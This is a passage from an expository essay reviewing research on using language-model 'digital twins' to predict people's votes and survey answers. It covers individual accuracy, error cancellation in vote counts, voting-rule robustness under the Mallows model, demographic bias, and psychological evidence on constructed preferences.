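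An individual model is supposed to capture how one person's views differ from another's, so the correlation across people is the more relevant measure. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap between the two studies' results. For GSS questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues also estimated a correlation of 0.64 between participants and the twins with the most data, compared with 0.76 between participants' original answers and their retest. Their statistical method tends to give higher figures than the ordinary correlation Peng used, but hardly by enough to explain the difference between 0.20 and 0.64. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how similar the new questions were to the old ones.

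### Choosing between policies in Brazil

The evidence closest to actual voting comes from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. A website asked volunteers to choose between two proposals at a time, such as fighting tax evasion and privatizing more state-owned companies. Most of the proposals came from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The site's 67 proposals made 2,211 possible pairs, but the 267 people in the data made only about 33 choices each, so predictions would be useful for filling in the rest.

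In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and tested them on the other half. The best model matched 77% of the choices and three others matched between 69% and 70%, compared with the 50% that a coin toss would match.

The 77% comes from testing the model on new people, using proposals it had already seen in training. For each person, the model had only demographic information such as age, education and political leaning, and none of the person's own choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño's 2026 thesis, reprints the study and presents it as a test of whether digital twins can predict people's views on proposals they haven't evaluated. The 77% doesn't show this, because the test included no new proposals. A predicted vote usually involves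 a new proposal and a person whose earlier choices the model has seen.

The models may also have done well by learning which proposals were popular. If 75% of participants prefer clean energy to privatization, predicting clean energy for everyone will be right 75% of the time. Gudiño and colleagues compared their models with a different rule that assumes people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the party-line rule can't make a prediction. This shows the models had learned something besides party loyalty, but they could still have been learning which proposals were popular.

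In another test, the researchers gave the model some of each person's own choices and had it predict others, including choices that involved new proposals. These predictions reproduced the whole group's ranking of the proposals better than predictions based on demographics alone. However, the researchers don't report how many of each person's choices the model predicted correctly, which we would need to know to judge an individual model.

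Some of the models also had a more basic problem. They gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. These were mostly small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are probably steadier. Even so, nobody should count a predicted vote without first checking that it stays the same when the order is swapped. The thesis keeps the original study's conclusion that language models aren't ready for a full system of this kind.

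### How far accuracy falls

None of these studies tested the same twins on questions that were progressively less similar to the ones people had already answered, so we can't plot precisely how the value of personal data changes with similarity. But we can compare how much personal data helped prediction at different levels of similarity.

The 27 questions that Park and colleagues removed were the closest to the interview, which had covered almost the same things. Including them raised the interview-based twins' overall accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%, which implies that the twins matched about 89% of the answers to those 27. Many of these questions were also easier because they were about simple facts, such as where someone was born.

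On the other 150 GSS questions, twins given both the interview and survey answers scored about 12 points higher than twins given demographics. Part of this gain came from questions whose answers were in the interview. In a separate analysis, Park and colleagues left out the 80 questions that the interviews were most likely to answer directly. The interview-based twins still scored higher, reaching 79% of retest agreement compared with 71% for the demographic twins.

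In Peng's new studies, compared with demographics, personal data raised accuracy by 0.2 points and the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20. In the economic games, it didn't help. So when a question is different enough from any a person has answered, an individual model seems to be little more than a model of that person's demographic group.

Training a model specially for the task may not solve this. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a company's model that was trained on more than 12 million published results to predict how groups, not individuals, answer surveys. It was as accurate as Opus 5.5 on opinion surveys of the kinds in its training data, but less accurate on new questions. There, about 4.7% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. On one transit company's survey,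 an earlier version did worse than it would have done with no adjustments for different groups.

A question can also become new because the world has changed. Zhang and Ma predicted answers that people gave at different times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving the models the date and recent events didn't consistently improve their predictions, even though the models usually recognized the information. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a model of a person months after building it.

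In the food charity example, a twin of rater B that was given many of B's choices between need and distance could probably predict another such choice quite well. If B has also talked at length about food safety, the twin might do reasonably well on the question about the broken refrigerator. But if B has never said anything related to whether the charity should accept a donation from a tobacco company, the twin's answer to that question will mostly reflect what people like B tend to think, and the vote count won't distinguish it from the other two answers.

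### Whose answers the models miss

The studies fairly consistently found lower accuracy for people with less education. Peng's twins showed this gap, and all six Brazilian models were less accurate for people who hadn't been to college. The gap was smaller for Park's twins with the most data, but only about 24 participants (2.3%, compared with a target of 10.6%) hadn't finished high school, which is too few to tell us much.

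Findings on politics are less consistent. The Brazilian models did better for liberals than for centrists or conservatives, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Peng's twins did best for moderates. In Park's study, the accuracy of the best-informed twins varied by 5.2 points across seven political groups, but participants' own retest agreement varied by the same amount. Some groups may therefore be harder to predict because their members answer less consistently, rather than because the model is biased against them.

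Within any group, the models are least accurate for people whose views are unusual. Zhang and Ma found that twins' predictions tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since any cautious prediction will be closer to the middle than the most extreme answers are. As a result, people with strong views are likely to have twins with milder ones.

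People who disagree with the majority have the most to gain from an individual model, because the majority-answer baseline is always wrong about them. In Park's study, 40.7% of GSS answers differed from the most common one. The twins with the most data matched 72.8% of all answers. Even if they matched every majority answer, they must also have matched at least a third of the minority answers, and they probably matched more. For the demographic twins, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 3%. Anyone who plans to count predicted votes should report accuracy on minority answers separately, because a model can score high overall while almost never predicting dissent.

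## Whether errors cancel when predicted votes are counted

Predicted votes can be wrong for many individuals and still produce the same winner as their real votes. Suppose 1,000 voters choose between A and B, and 550 of them favor A. Each voter's model has an 80% chance of predicting their vote correctly, whichever option they favor, and the errors are independent. On average, A loses 110 votes to these errors and gains 90, so its expected count is 530. The count typically varies by about 13 votes, so A wins about 99% of the time even though about 200 predictions are wrong.

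Now suppose that the models misread 25% of A's supporters and 15% of B's. Accuracy hardly changes, but B usually wins:

| | Even-handed errors | Uneven errors |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters misread | 20% | 25% |
| B's supporters misread | 20% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 79.5% |
| A's expected count | 530 | 480 |
| Chance that A wins | 99% | 5% |

If s is the share of voters who favor A, and the models misread a share a of A's supporters and b of B's, then A's predicted share of the vote is on average

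s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

The errors cancel only if as many votes move one way as the other, that is, if s × a = (1 − s) × b. When both sides have the same error rate, the larger side loses more votes than it gains. At 80% accuracy, A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6. This doesn't change the winner if a simple majority decides, but it can change the result if the rules require two thirds. A proposal with 75% support would get a predicted 65% and fail.

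In a close vote, a small imbalance in the errors can change the winner. If A leads B by 51% to 49% and the models mispredict 21% of A's supporters and 19% of B's, A's expected share of the predicted vote is 49.6%. Adding voters makes the wrong result more likely because it reduces random variation. With 100,000 voters, B wins nearly every time.

### Rankings that scatter around the truth

With three or more options, a model can get a voter's ranking partly right. Kahng and colleagues describe such errors with the Mallows model, a formula from 1957. To compare two rankings, we count the pairs of options that they put in opposite orders and call that number d. The probability that an individual model produces a particular ranking at distance d from the voter's true one is

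φᵈ / Z

where φ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra misplaced pair multiplies the probability by φ. If φ is near 0, the model is almost always right, and if it is 1, every ranking is equally likely.

For example, rater A at the food charity ranked P first, R second and Q third. With φ at 0.5, the predictions would come out like this:

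| Predicted ranking | Misplaced pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| P, R, Q | 0 | 38% |
| R, P, Q | 1 | 19% |
| P, Q, R | 1 | 19% |
| R, Q, P | 2 | 9.5% |
| Q, P, R | 2 | 9.5% |
| Q, R, P | 3 | 5% |

The model reverses P and R, which are neighbors in A's ranking, a third of the time, and P and Q, which are further apart, 24% of the time.

People usually apply the Mallows model to voters who are all trying to identify one correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead assume that each voter has their own true ranking, and treat the scatter around it as error in the computer's predictions. This suits virtual democracy, because designers train and test the models of individual voters on pairs of options.

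The noise level φ implied by a test score depends on how hard the test questions were. A model that orders 90% of neighboring pairs correctly has a φ of 0.11. If a model instead orders a voter's first and tenth choices correctly 90% of the time, the formula gives a φ of about 0.71, and such a model gets only 58% of neighboring pairs right.

### What the Borda theorem guarantees

Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count withstands this kind of noise. Take two options and compare the average number of Borda points they would get per voter if everybody's true ranking were known. If the gap is large enough, a count of the predicted rankings will put the two options in the right order with probability at least

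1 − εⁿ

where n is the number of voters and ε can be any positive number we choose. With ε at 0.5 and 20 voters, the chance of a mistake is below one in a million. A smaller ε or noisier models require a larger gap, but the required gap doesn't grow with the number of voters.

The proof starts from the fact that, under the Mallows model, the probability that a single voter's prediction moves an option up or down by s or more places falls exponentially as s grows. To shift the option's average score by s points, the n voters' displacements must add up to n × s. Since the errors are independent, the probabilities of the individual displacements multiply, and the product soon becomes tiny.

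The required gap can be very large. With φ and ε both at 0.5, the constants in the proof put it at about 22 points per voter, which is impossible with fewer than 23 options. The theorem therefore does not help a group choosing among three proposals, although it can apply when a charity ranks hundreds of possible recipients.

The researchers' simulations, which used 100 voters and 40 options, are more reassuring about smaller elections. In one set, where the voters' true rankings were all similar, prediction errors never reversed any pair of options in the Borda result when φ was 0.3 or below. Noisier predictions did reverse some pairs, mostly those with nearly equal scores.

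### Why following the majority can fail

Many other voting rules lack such a guarantee. If majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and P to R, a large family of rules, including Copeland's rule and the Schulze method, which the Habermolt website uses, always ranks the options P, Q, R. Kahng and colleagues proved that for any noise level between 0 and 1 there are elections in which every rule in this family will probably get the order wrong, even though all the majorities are large.

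A small version of their counterexample uses the same 1,000 voters. Suppose 550 of them rank P first, Q second and R third, while the other 450 rank Q first, R second and P third. With φ at 0.5, the expected results are:

| Pair | True votes | Expected predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 550 to 450 | 474 to 526 |
| P against R | 550 to 450 | 569 to 431 |
| Q against R | 1,000 to 0 | 667 to 333 |

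P should win, but on the predicted rankings Q wins about 96% of the time. The 550 voters who prefer P to Q rank the two next to each other, so their models often swap them. The other 450 rank Q first and P last, so their models swap them less often. The errors are therefore uneven, as in the opening example, even though nothing in the models favors Q. Adding more voters would again make the wrong result more certain.

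The Borda count would be stable in this election. Q gets 1,450 points to P's 1,100 on the true rankings, and an expected 1,193 to 1,043 on the predicted ones. But Q wins even though 55% of voters rank P first, so this stability is no advantage to someone who thinks P should win. Robustness to error is a good reason to prefer Borda only for people who would also accept it in a live vote.

Kahng and colleagues note that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because a large gap in Borda points is not the same as a large majority. The second theorem also shows only that such elections exist, not that they are common.

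### Errors that models share

Neither the Borda count nor any other rule would have made A win in the opening example, since with two options Borda is the same as a majority vote. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same noise level, so it doesn't cover that example. It also assumes that the noise is independent across voters, which is harder to defend when the voters are models built in the same way.

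A shared error is a mistake that many individual models make in the same direction. The food charity's models made one when Q's refrigerator broke, because neither of their two features reflected the breakdown. A thousand more models with the same two features would have made the same error.

Language models can take such news into account, but they add another source of shared error. If every voter's model is built on one company's language model, predictions will rely on the same assumption about people in general wherever voters' own answers don't settle a question.

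Models can share errors even if those errors show no bias over the long run. Suppose the language model behind the 1,000 individual models favors either A or B on each question. On half the questions, the individual models mispredict 30% of A's 550 supporters and 10% of B's 450, and on the other half these rates are reversed. Average accuracy is still 80%, and neither side has an advantage over many questions. But A's expected count on any one question is either 430 or 630, so A wins only half the time.

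The correlation between the errors of any two models in this example is only 0.0625. A standard formula gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative about the total:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ (rho) is the correlation. For the 1,000 models, this is about 16. A million models would still be worth only 16, so a large electorate gives no protection. Testing the system on a hundred past questions and averaging the errors might not reveal the problem either, since the tilts would largely cancel across questions.

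### Emulated votes in three presidential elections

Some of the clearest evidence on shared error comes from *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026). It tested how well two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, could predict how 10,912 American survey respondents said they had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models received a short profile of each respondent covering race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. A digital twin would have much more data, so these results may overstate its errors.

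Both models matched about 85% of individual votes in 2020, and the total Democratic share was off by only 3.1 points for Claude and 1.4 for Llama. The errors within groups were much larger. These are Claude's errors in the Democratic share, in percentage points:

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| All voters (size of error) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

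In 2016, the predicted total was almost perfect because the predictions made men too Republican and women too Democratic by similar amounts, and the electorate contained enough of both for the errors to cancel. If the same errors occurred in a trade union whose members were 90% men, the predicted Democratic share would be about 7.6 points too low. A system that predicts national elections well could therefore fail in a smaller organization with a different membership.

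Some errors were specific to one group and year. In 2020, both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by nearly 14 points, although this group had only 89 members. The error for Black voters was within a point.

Qi and colleagues predicted each vote five times and took the most common answer, but this made no significant difference to the largest error for any racial group. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters, so there was hardly any random variation for repetition to remove.

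### How likely votes become uniform blocs

Predicting each person's most likely vote can make the total wrong even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters live in town and 400 in the country. In town, 55% favor A over B, and in the country only 10% do, so A should get 330 + 40 = 370 votes. A model based only on where people live will predict A for every town voter and B for every country voter. A then wins by 600 to 400 instead of losing by 630 to 370, even though the model predicts 69% of individual votes correctly.

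Adding up the probabilities instead of rounding them would give the correct total of 370. This works only if the model's probabilities reflect real uncertainty. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a voter's gender, it assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other in all 20 repetitions. The implied gender gap was 18 times the real one. With the full profile, the implied gap was still about 3.6 times the real gap in 2020. Averaging repeated predictions hardly helped because the answers did not vary.

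Leaving gender out of the profile worked better, reducing the largest error for either gender by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama without a significant loss of accuracy. Leaving out education also helped with Claude. But removing race raised the average error across racial groups by about 40%, and Claude's predicted Democratic share among Black voters went from about right to 18.5 points too low. Removing all demographic information for the sake of fairness would therefore have reduced the gender error but made the racial error worse.

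Asking for fairness could also increase error. When Qi and colleagues added an instruction to avoid underrepresenting the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community, Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 roughly doubled, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The instruction is based on the assumption that members of a community vote alike, which was already a source of error.

Majumdar and co-authors found a more hopeful result when they studied how language models' biases and inconsistencies affect fair methods of collective choice. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, AI-generated choices agreed with human ones more consistently for the group than for individuals, under several ways of combining votes and with both commercial and open models. This fits the fact that combining votes removes errors that differ from voter to voter, though it leaves errors common to a group.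 A voting rule that performed well in those tests could still fail if the errors all favored one option.

### Polls without respondents

Pollsters face the same problem when they replace respondents with language models, because they care about totals, not individuals. According to the Pew Research Center, earlier studies commonly found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement.

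Pew then ran its own test of whether AI-generated data could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the data did so poorly, with particularly large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Although Pew calls its simulated respondents "digital twins", it tested how well whole samples reproduced public opinion, not whether a twin could stand in for a particular person. The test is therefore better evidence about totals than about individual models trained on a rater's own answers.

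According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers almost universal. Language models can exaggerate differences between groups while understating disagreement within them, as the town and country example shows. Real opinion in town was split 55 to 45, but the predicted votes there were unanimous. The predictions also widened the gap between town and country from 45 points to 100.

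*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading language models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by characteristics such as age, income and education. Overall, their answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were also worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. So a count that relied on these models could be further from the truth than one that ignored group differences.

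Ratto also found that different models sometimes distort the same group's answers in different ways. Building voters' models on several companies' software might therefore make some of the errors offset one another, but it wouldn't remove them all. In Qi's study, Claude and Llama, which come from different companies, both overstated men's support for Republicans in all three elections.

*Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data and polling averages with the actual results of 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large misses. The paper is from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this conclusion. The polls had errors of their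 own, and human samples can also be wrong in one direction, for example if one party's supporters are less willing to answer.

### Filling in votes on consultation platforms

Public consultation platforms come closer to virtual democracy, because they predict a participant's missing votes from that person's other votes. Lequeu and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on 14 consultations. Four were new datasets from the French-founded platform Make.org, with nearly 90,000 participants and more than a million votes between them.

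The largest, on the future of Europe, had 54,421 participants and 4,366 propositions, but each person voted on only about 16. If the table were completed, more than 99% of its votes would be predictions.

The researchers hid some of the real votes, predicted them, and then checked both the individual predictions and the overall results. To show how the two can differ, they give an example in which 75% of the hidden votes are predicted correctly, yet a proposition's approval falls from 80% to 40%, making a popular idea look unpopular.

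Their measure of individual accuracy, which weighted catching approvals and catching rejections equally, barely predicted which methods preserved the collective picture. For instance, it explained only 5% of the variation in how often a method produced plausible approval rates. The most accurate method, which treats participants and propositions as a network, ranked only fifth on plausible approval rates and sixth on preserving the views of groups.

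None of the methods passed the tests for a faithful overall picture:

| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the completed table give each proposition an approval rate within the 95% margin of error of the real votes? | No method managed this for more than 95% of propositions in any consultation |
| How far off is approval in the worst-predicted group, averaged over propositions? | 21.7 points with the best method |
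| Do people who voted alike still form the same opinion groups? | 22.9 out of 100 with the best method |

These tests are demanding. The first treats the people who voted on a proposition as typical of those who didn't, but people may skip propositions for reasons related to their views. The second uses the worst group each time, and a group with few hidden votes can look badly distorted by chance. If a group has five hidden votes, one wrong prediction can change its approval by 20 points. A stronger language model might also do better than Qwen3-8B, the small one that Lequeu and colleagues asked directly for predictions. They could use it only on the three smaller consultations with demographic data.

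But the failures are too widespread to dismiss. When the methods were given more of each person's votes, they predicted individual votes more accurately and distorted groups' approval less, but the plausibility of overall approval rates and the stability of opinion groups changed little. So collecting more answers from each person would not be enough to make the totals trustworthy.

A total can also be right even if the predictions contain no information about individuals. Polis fills gaps with averages, which leaves each proposition's overall approval unchanged but gives identical entries to people who would have disagreed with one another. Lequeu and colleagues describe a similar danger when two groups hold opposite views on two propositions. A method that predicts 50% support from both groups on both propositions treats the groups equally but erases the disagreement that the consultation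 should have revealed.

### What a minority loses under averaging

Even perfect predictions can leave a minority with little influence if the system averages people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how often the minority gets its way when two groups disagree. They used a simple case in which everyone within a group has the same weights, both groups report them honestly, and the two groups' weights have the same overall size.

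We can picture each group's list of weights as an arrow. The further apart the arrows point, the more often the groups disagree. The averaged weights form a third arrow between them, closer to the majority's. If options are equally likely to differ in every direction, the minority wins a share of the disputes equal to

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the two groups)

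For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Comparisons on which they agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority never gets its proportional 30%, and it does worst when it disagrees most. When the arrows point in exactly opposite directions, the average points in the majority's direction, so the minority loses every time.

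An ordinary majority vote on each case would be even harsher on the minority, which would lose every dispute at any angle. Averaging is a compromise between the two groups, but it gives the minority less than its proportional share.

The compromise can disappear if people answer strategically. In the 90° case, the majority could report weights about 25° away from its true ones, on the side opposite the minority's. The average would then match the majority's true weights exactly. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always do this, whatever weights the minority reports, and that it wins every dispute in any stable outcome of this game, though some versions of the game have none. Coordinating thousands of people's practice answers would be difficult, but a well-organized bloc within a company or a party might manage it.

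Chandak and colleagues present their proportional voting rules, which keep the models separate, as a response to Feffer's criticism. Under their basic guarantee, if 20% of voters agree on every decision, about 20% of the decisions should go to an option that someone in that group supports.

With predicted votes, however, the guarantee applies to the predictions. Suppose 20 voters out of 100 agree on ten decisions in a row, so they are due two of them. If the models predict each vote with 80% accuracy and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all ten of a person's votes correctly is about 11%. Only about two of the 20 will appear to have supported the group's choice every time, and a bloc that small is due nothing under the basic guarantee. The group may still win some decisions under the rule, since about 16 of its members will appear to agree on any one of them. But random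 errors alone can cost the group its guaranteed share, even when they are balanced enough that the majority still wins its votes.

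## Whether there is an answer to predict before the question is put

Measuring a model's errors assumes that each rater has an answer for the model to get right or wrong. Psychologists who study decisions have found that people often work out what they prefer only when they are asked, and that how they are asked affects the answer. They call this preference construction.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), borrows a story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third best describes preferences among options that are important, complicated or unfamiliar. A question the rater has never seen is likely to be unfamiliar, so a model of that rater may often be predicting a preference that doesn't exist yet. Lichtenstein and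 Slovic, in a 2006 book also called *The Construction of Preference*, add that people build their preferences from whatever cues are at hand, even misleading ones.

### Two bets worth the same

The classic evidence is the preference reversal, in which a person prefers one option when asked in one way and the other when asked in a different way. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced reversals on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents each. They offered players two bets:

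- The safe bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet wins 9 chips on average. For the safe bet this is (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12, and for the long shot it is (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12.

Each player first chose between a safe bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% wanted more money for the long shot.

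The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and then lower it too little to allow for the odds, while people who choose between bets give more weight to the odds. If a group voted on the two bets by show of hands, the result would be close to a tie, but the long shot would win 88 to 12 if each person's vote went to the bet they priced higher. A model that perfectly predicted the choices would therefore lead to a different conclusion about what the group wanted than a model that perfectly predicted the prices.

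In a 1968 recording in Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*, she questions a man who chose one bet over another all three times, although he bid more for the other. Some people stuck to both answers even when this let the experimenters take money from them through a series of trades.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work on reversals. Even with better incentives and economists in charge, they still found reversals. Reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can learn consistent preferences about bets. Raters who answer practice questions get repetition, but usually no feedback or penalties.

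The effect also occurs with public decisions. In one experiment Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people received the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programs equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. People seem to choose based on whatever matters most to them, which makes the choice easy to justify, whereas filling in a number requires them to weigh lives against money.

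The food-rescue participants compared recipients and then gave points to each factor, and some changed their minds between these two similar tasks. The form of a ballot may also affect people's preferences. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a research agenda for online democracy, treats forming preferences as part of the process of asking for them. It suggests that a ballot on which people approve or reject each option will encourage yes-or-no preferences more than one that asks for a full ranking.

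### Answers without opinions behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an essay on whether survey answers reflect real political opinions. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

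Gradual changes of mind couldn't easily explain this. If people had been slowly changing their opinions, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but both predicted them about equally well. Converse concluded that many people had no settled opinion and answered more or less at random. If people either have a fixed view or toss a coin, the figure of 13 in 20, or 65%, implies that 30% have a fixed view, because half of the remaining 70% adds the other 35%.

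Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions might be the cause, since someone with a stable opinion could answer differently depending on how they happened to read the question. Both explanations are probably partly right. Either way, models of individuals could not reliably predict such answers, although they would still produce a vote for every person. Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent, with a retest agreement of 79.5%, but they answered again after two weeks rather than two years.

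Even people with firm opinions may be less attached to their answers than they think. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) discusses choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. The chapter covers choices between faces, risky choices and political opinions.

In a 2012 experiment on moral opinions, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey on a clipboard. Participants rated how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that an action can be permissible even if it might harm innocent people. When they turned the page, a patch on the form came off and revealed reversed wording for two of the statements, so their unchanged ratings now expressed the opposite view. The researchers then asked them to read out some of the statements and explain their answers. Sixty-nine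 percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

The researchers ran a similar experiment before Sweden's 2010 election. They secretly changed people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each person's total score put them in the opposite camp. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the total.

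Some participants may have been careless or too polite to object, and people can have an opinion and still be fooled about what they wrote. But if people will defend the reverse of their own answer, they may also accept a model's mistake, so showing raters their predicted votes may not be a reliable way to check them. For example, a Habermolt user who reads what her agent wrote and leaves it unchanged hasn't necessarily confirmed that it was her view.

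### Kidney choices repeated ten times

Virtual democracy often collects moral choices, and researchers usually ask for them only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked online workers which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The workers made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

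In the larger of two experiments, which provided usable data from 52 people, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize. They calculated each person's stability on each pair, which is the share of answers that went to the patient the person chose more often. The lowest possible stability is 50%.

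Stability averaged at least 99% on the three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

In one hard pair, patient A was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited 5 years for a kidney. Patient B was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited 3 years and would be able to work longer hours than A. A received 52.9% of the answers. Average stability was 86%, but it varied widely from person to person. Given that variation, any two of a person's answers would match about 80% of the time.

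This much wavering could change the result of a vote. If all 52 people voted on this pair on a randomly chosen day, and each wavered independently of the others, A would win about two-thirds of the time, B about a fifth of the time, and the rest would be ties. So even a live vote has no single result that a model could match.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on this pair compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted weights to each person's choices, with a formula much like the one for the food charity. On the hard pairs, people tended to waver more when their weights gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43). This is awkward for anyone building individual models, because close calls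 reveal the most about a person's weights, whereas almost any reasonable weights would predict the easy answers.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. A model trained on one session has at most 60 answers to learn from, so chance affects its predictions a good deal. Even for an imaginary person who always followed the same rule, models trained on single sessions matched on only 88.6% of pairs. The models used to compare different people were less noisy because they were trained on all of each person's sessions.

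These were people with no stake in the outcome. Doctors or kidney patients might be steadier, or might find the choices even harder.

### What people say while they decide

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, interviewed 20 Americans about choices of the same kind. The interviewers asked which facts about a patient should count, then presented three pairs of patients and discussed the reasons for each choice. One of the pairs was the hard one described above, and 12 of the 20 chose patient A.

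During the interview, four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said a patient's working hours shouldn't count, but began to treat the hours as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. Simon (2008) notes that preferences can shift during a decision. Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information might change those judgments. For example, someone who doesn't know how old a patient's children are may imagine toddlers one day and teenagers another.

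The interviews also suggest that a weighted sum describes people's thinking poorly. Ten participants did not value every feature at a fixed amount per unit. Some of them used thresholds, and some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Suppose a model gives 1 point for each dependent and 0.2 points for each year of life gained. A patient with two dependents and 10 years to gain scores 4, and a patient with one dependent and 14 years to gain scores 3.8, so the model chooses the first. A person who cares whether patients have dependents, but not how many, would choose the second, who has more years to gain.

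A designer could fix this by recording dependents as yes or no for that person. Features whose importance depends on other features are harder to deal with. One participant gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. The standard formula has only one weight for waiting time, so it can't represent this.

Keswani and colleagues had only three choices from each person and relied on what people said about their own reasoning. The choice-blindness experiments show how easily people can give reasons for a choice they never made. A formula can also predict well without describing how anyone thinks. Flexible models fitted to each participant's choices in Boerstler's larger experiment averaged 89% accuracy. So the interviews give reasons to expect individual models to have trouble on close calls, where the details of a person's reasoning can change the answer, but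 they don't show that such models must fail.

### Conflict within one person

A person may waver because neither option matters much to them, or because both matter a lot. One of Keswani's participants chose patient A in the hard pair because of the dependent, then added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model such a person mathematically. Their model gives each person several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family, each with its own ranking, whereas the usual models give each person one overall ranking. Someone choosing between saving a thousand people and saving their mother is conflicted, because strong priorities support opposite answers. If the choice is whether a trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, no priority supports either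 answer, so the person is indifferent.

The formula from the food charity treats a choice between recipients with opposite strengths the same as a choice between identical recipients. Suppose a rater's weights on need and nearness are (3, 3), one recipient scores (0.9, 0.1), and another scores (0.1, 0.9). Both have a utility of 3, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. It would also give 50% to each of two identical recipients.

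If the nearness of one recipient in each pair increases by 0.1, its utility rises by 0.3 and its chance of being chosen rises to 62% in both cases. This makes sense for the recipients that were exactly alike, since the rater might as well choose the closer one. But a rater who is torn between feeding the neediest people and keeping the drive short may be just as torn after a tiny change in distance.

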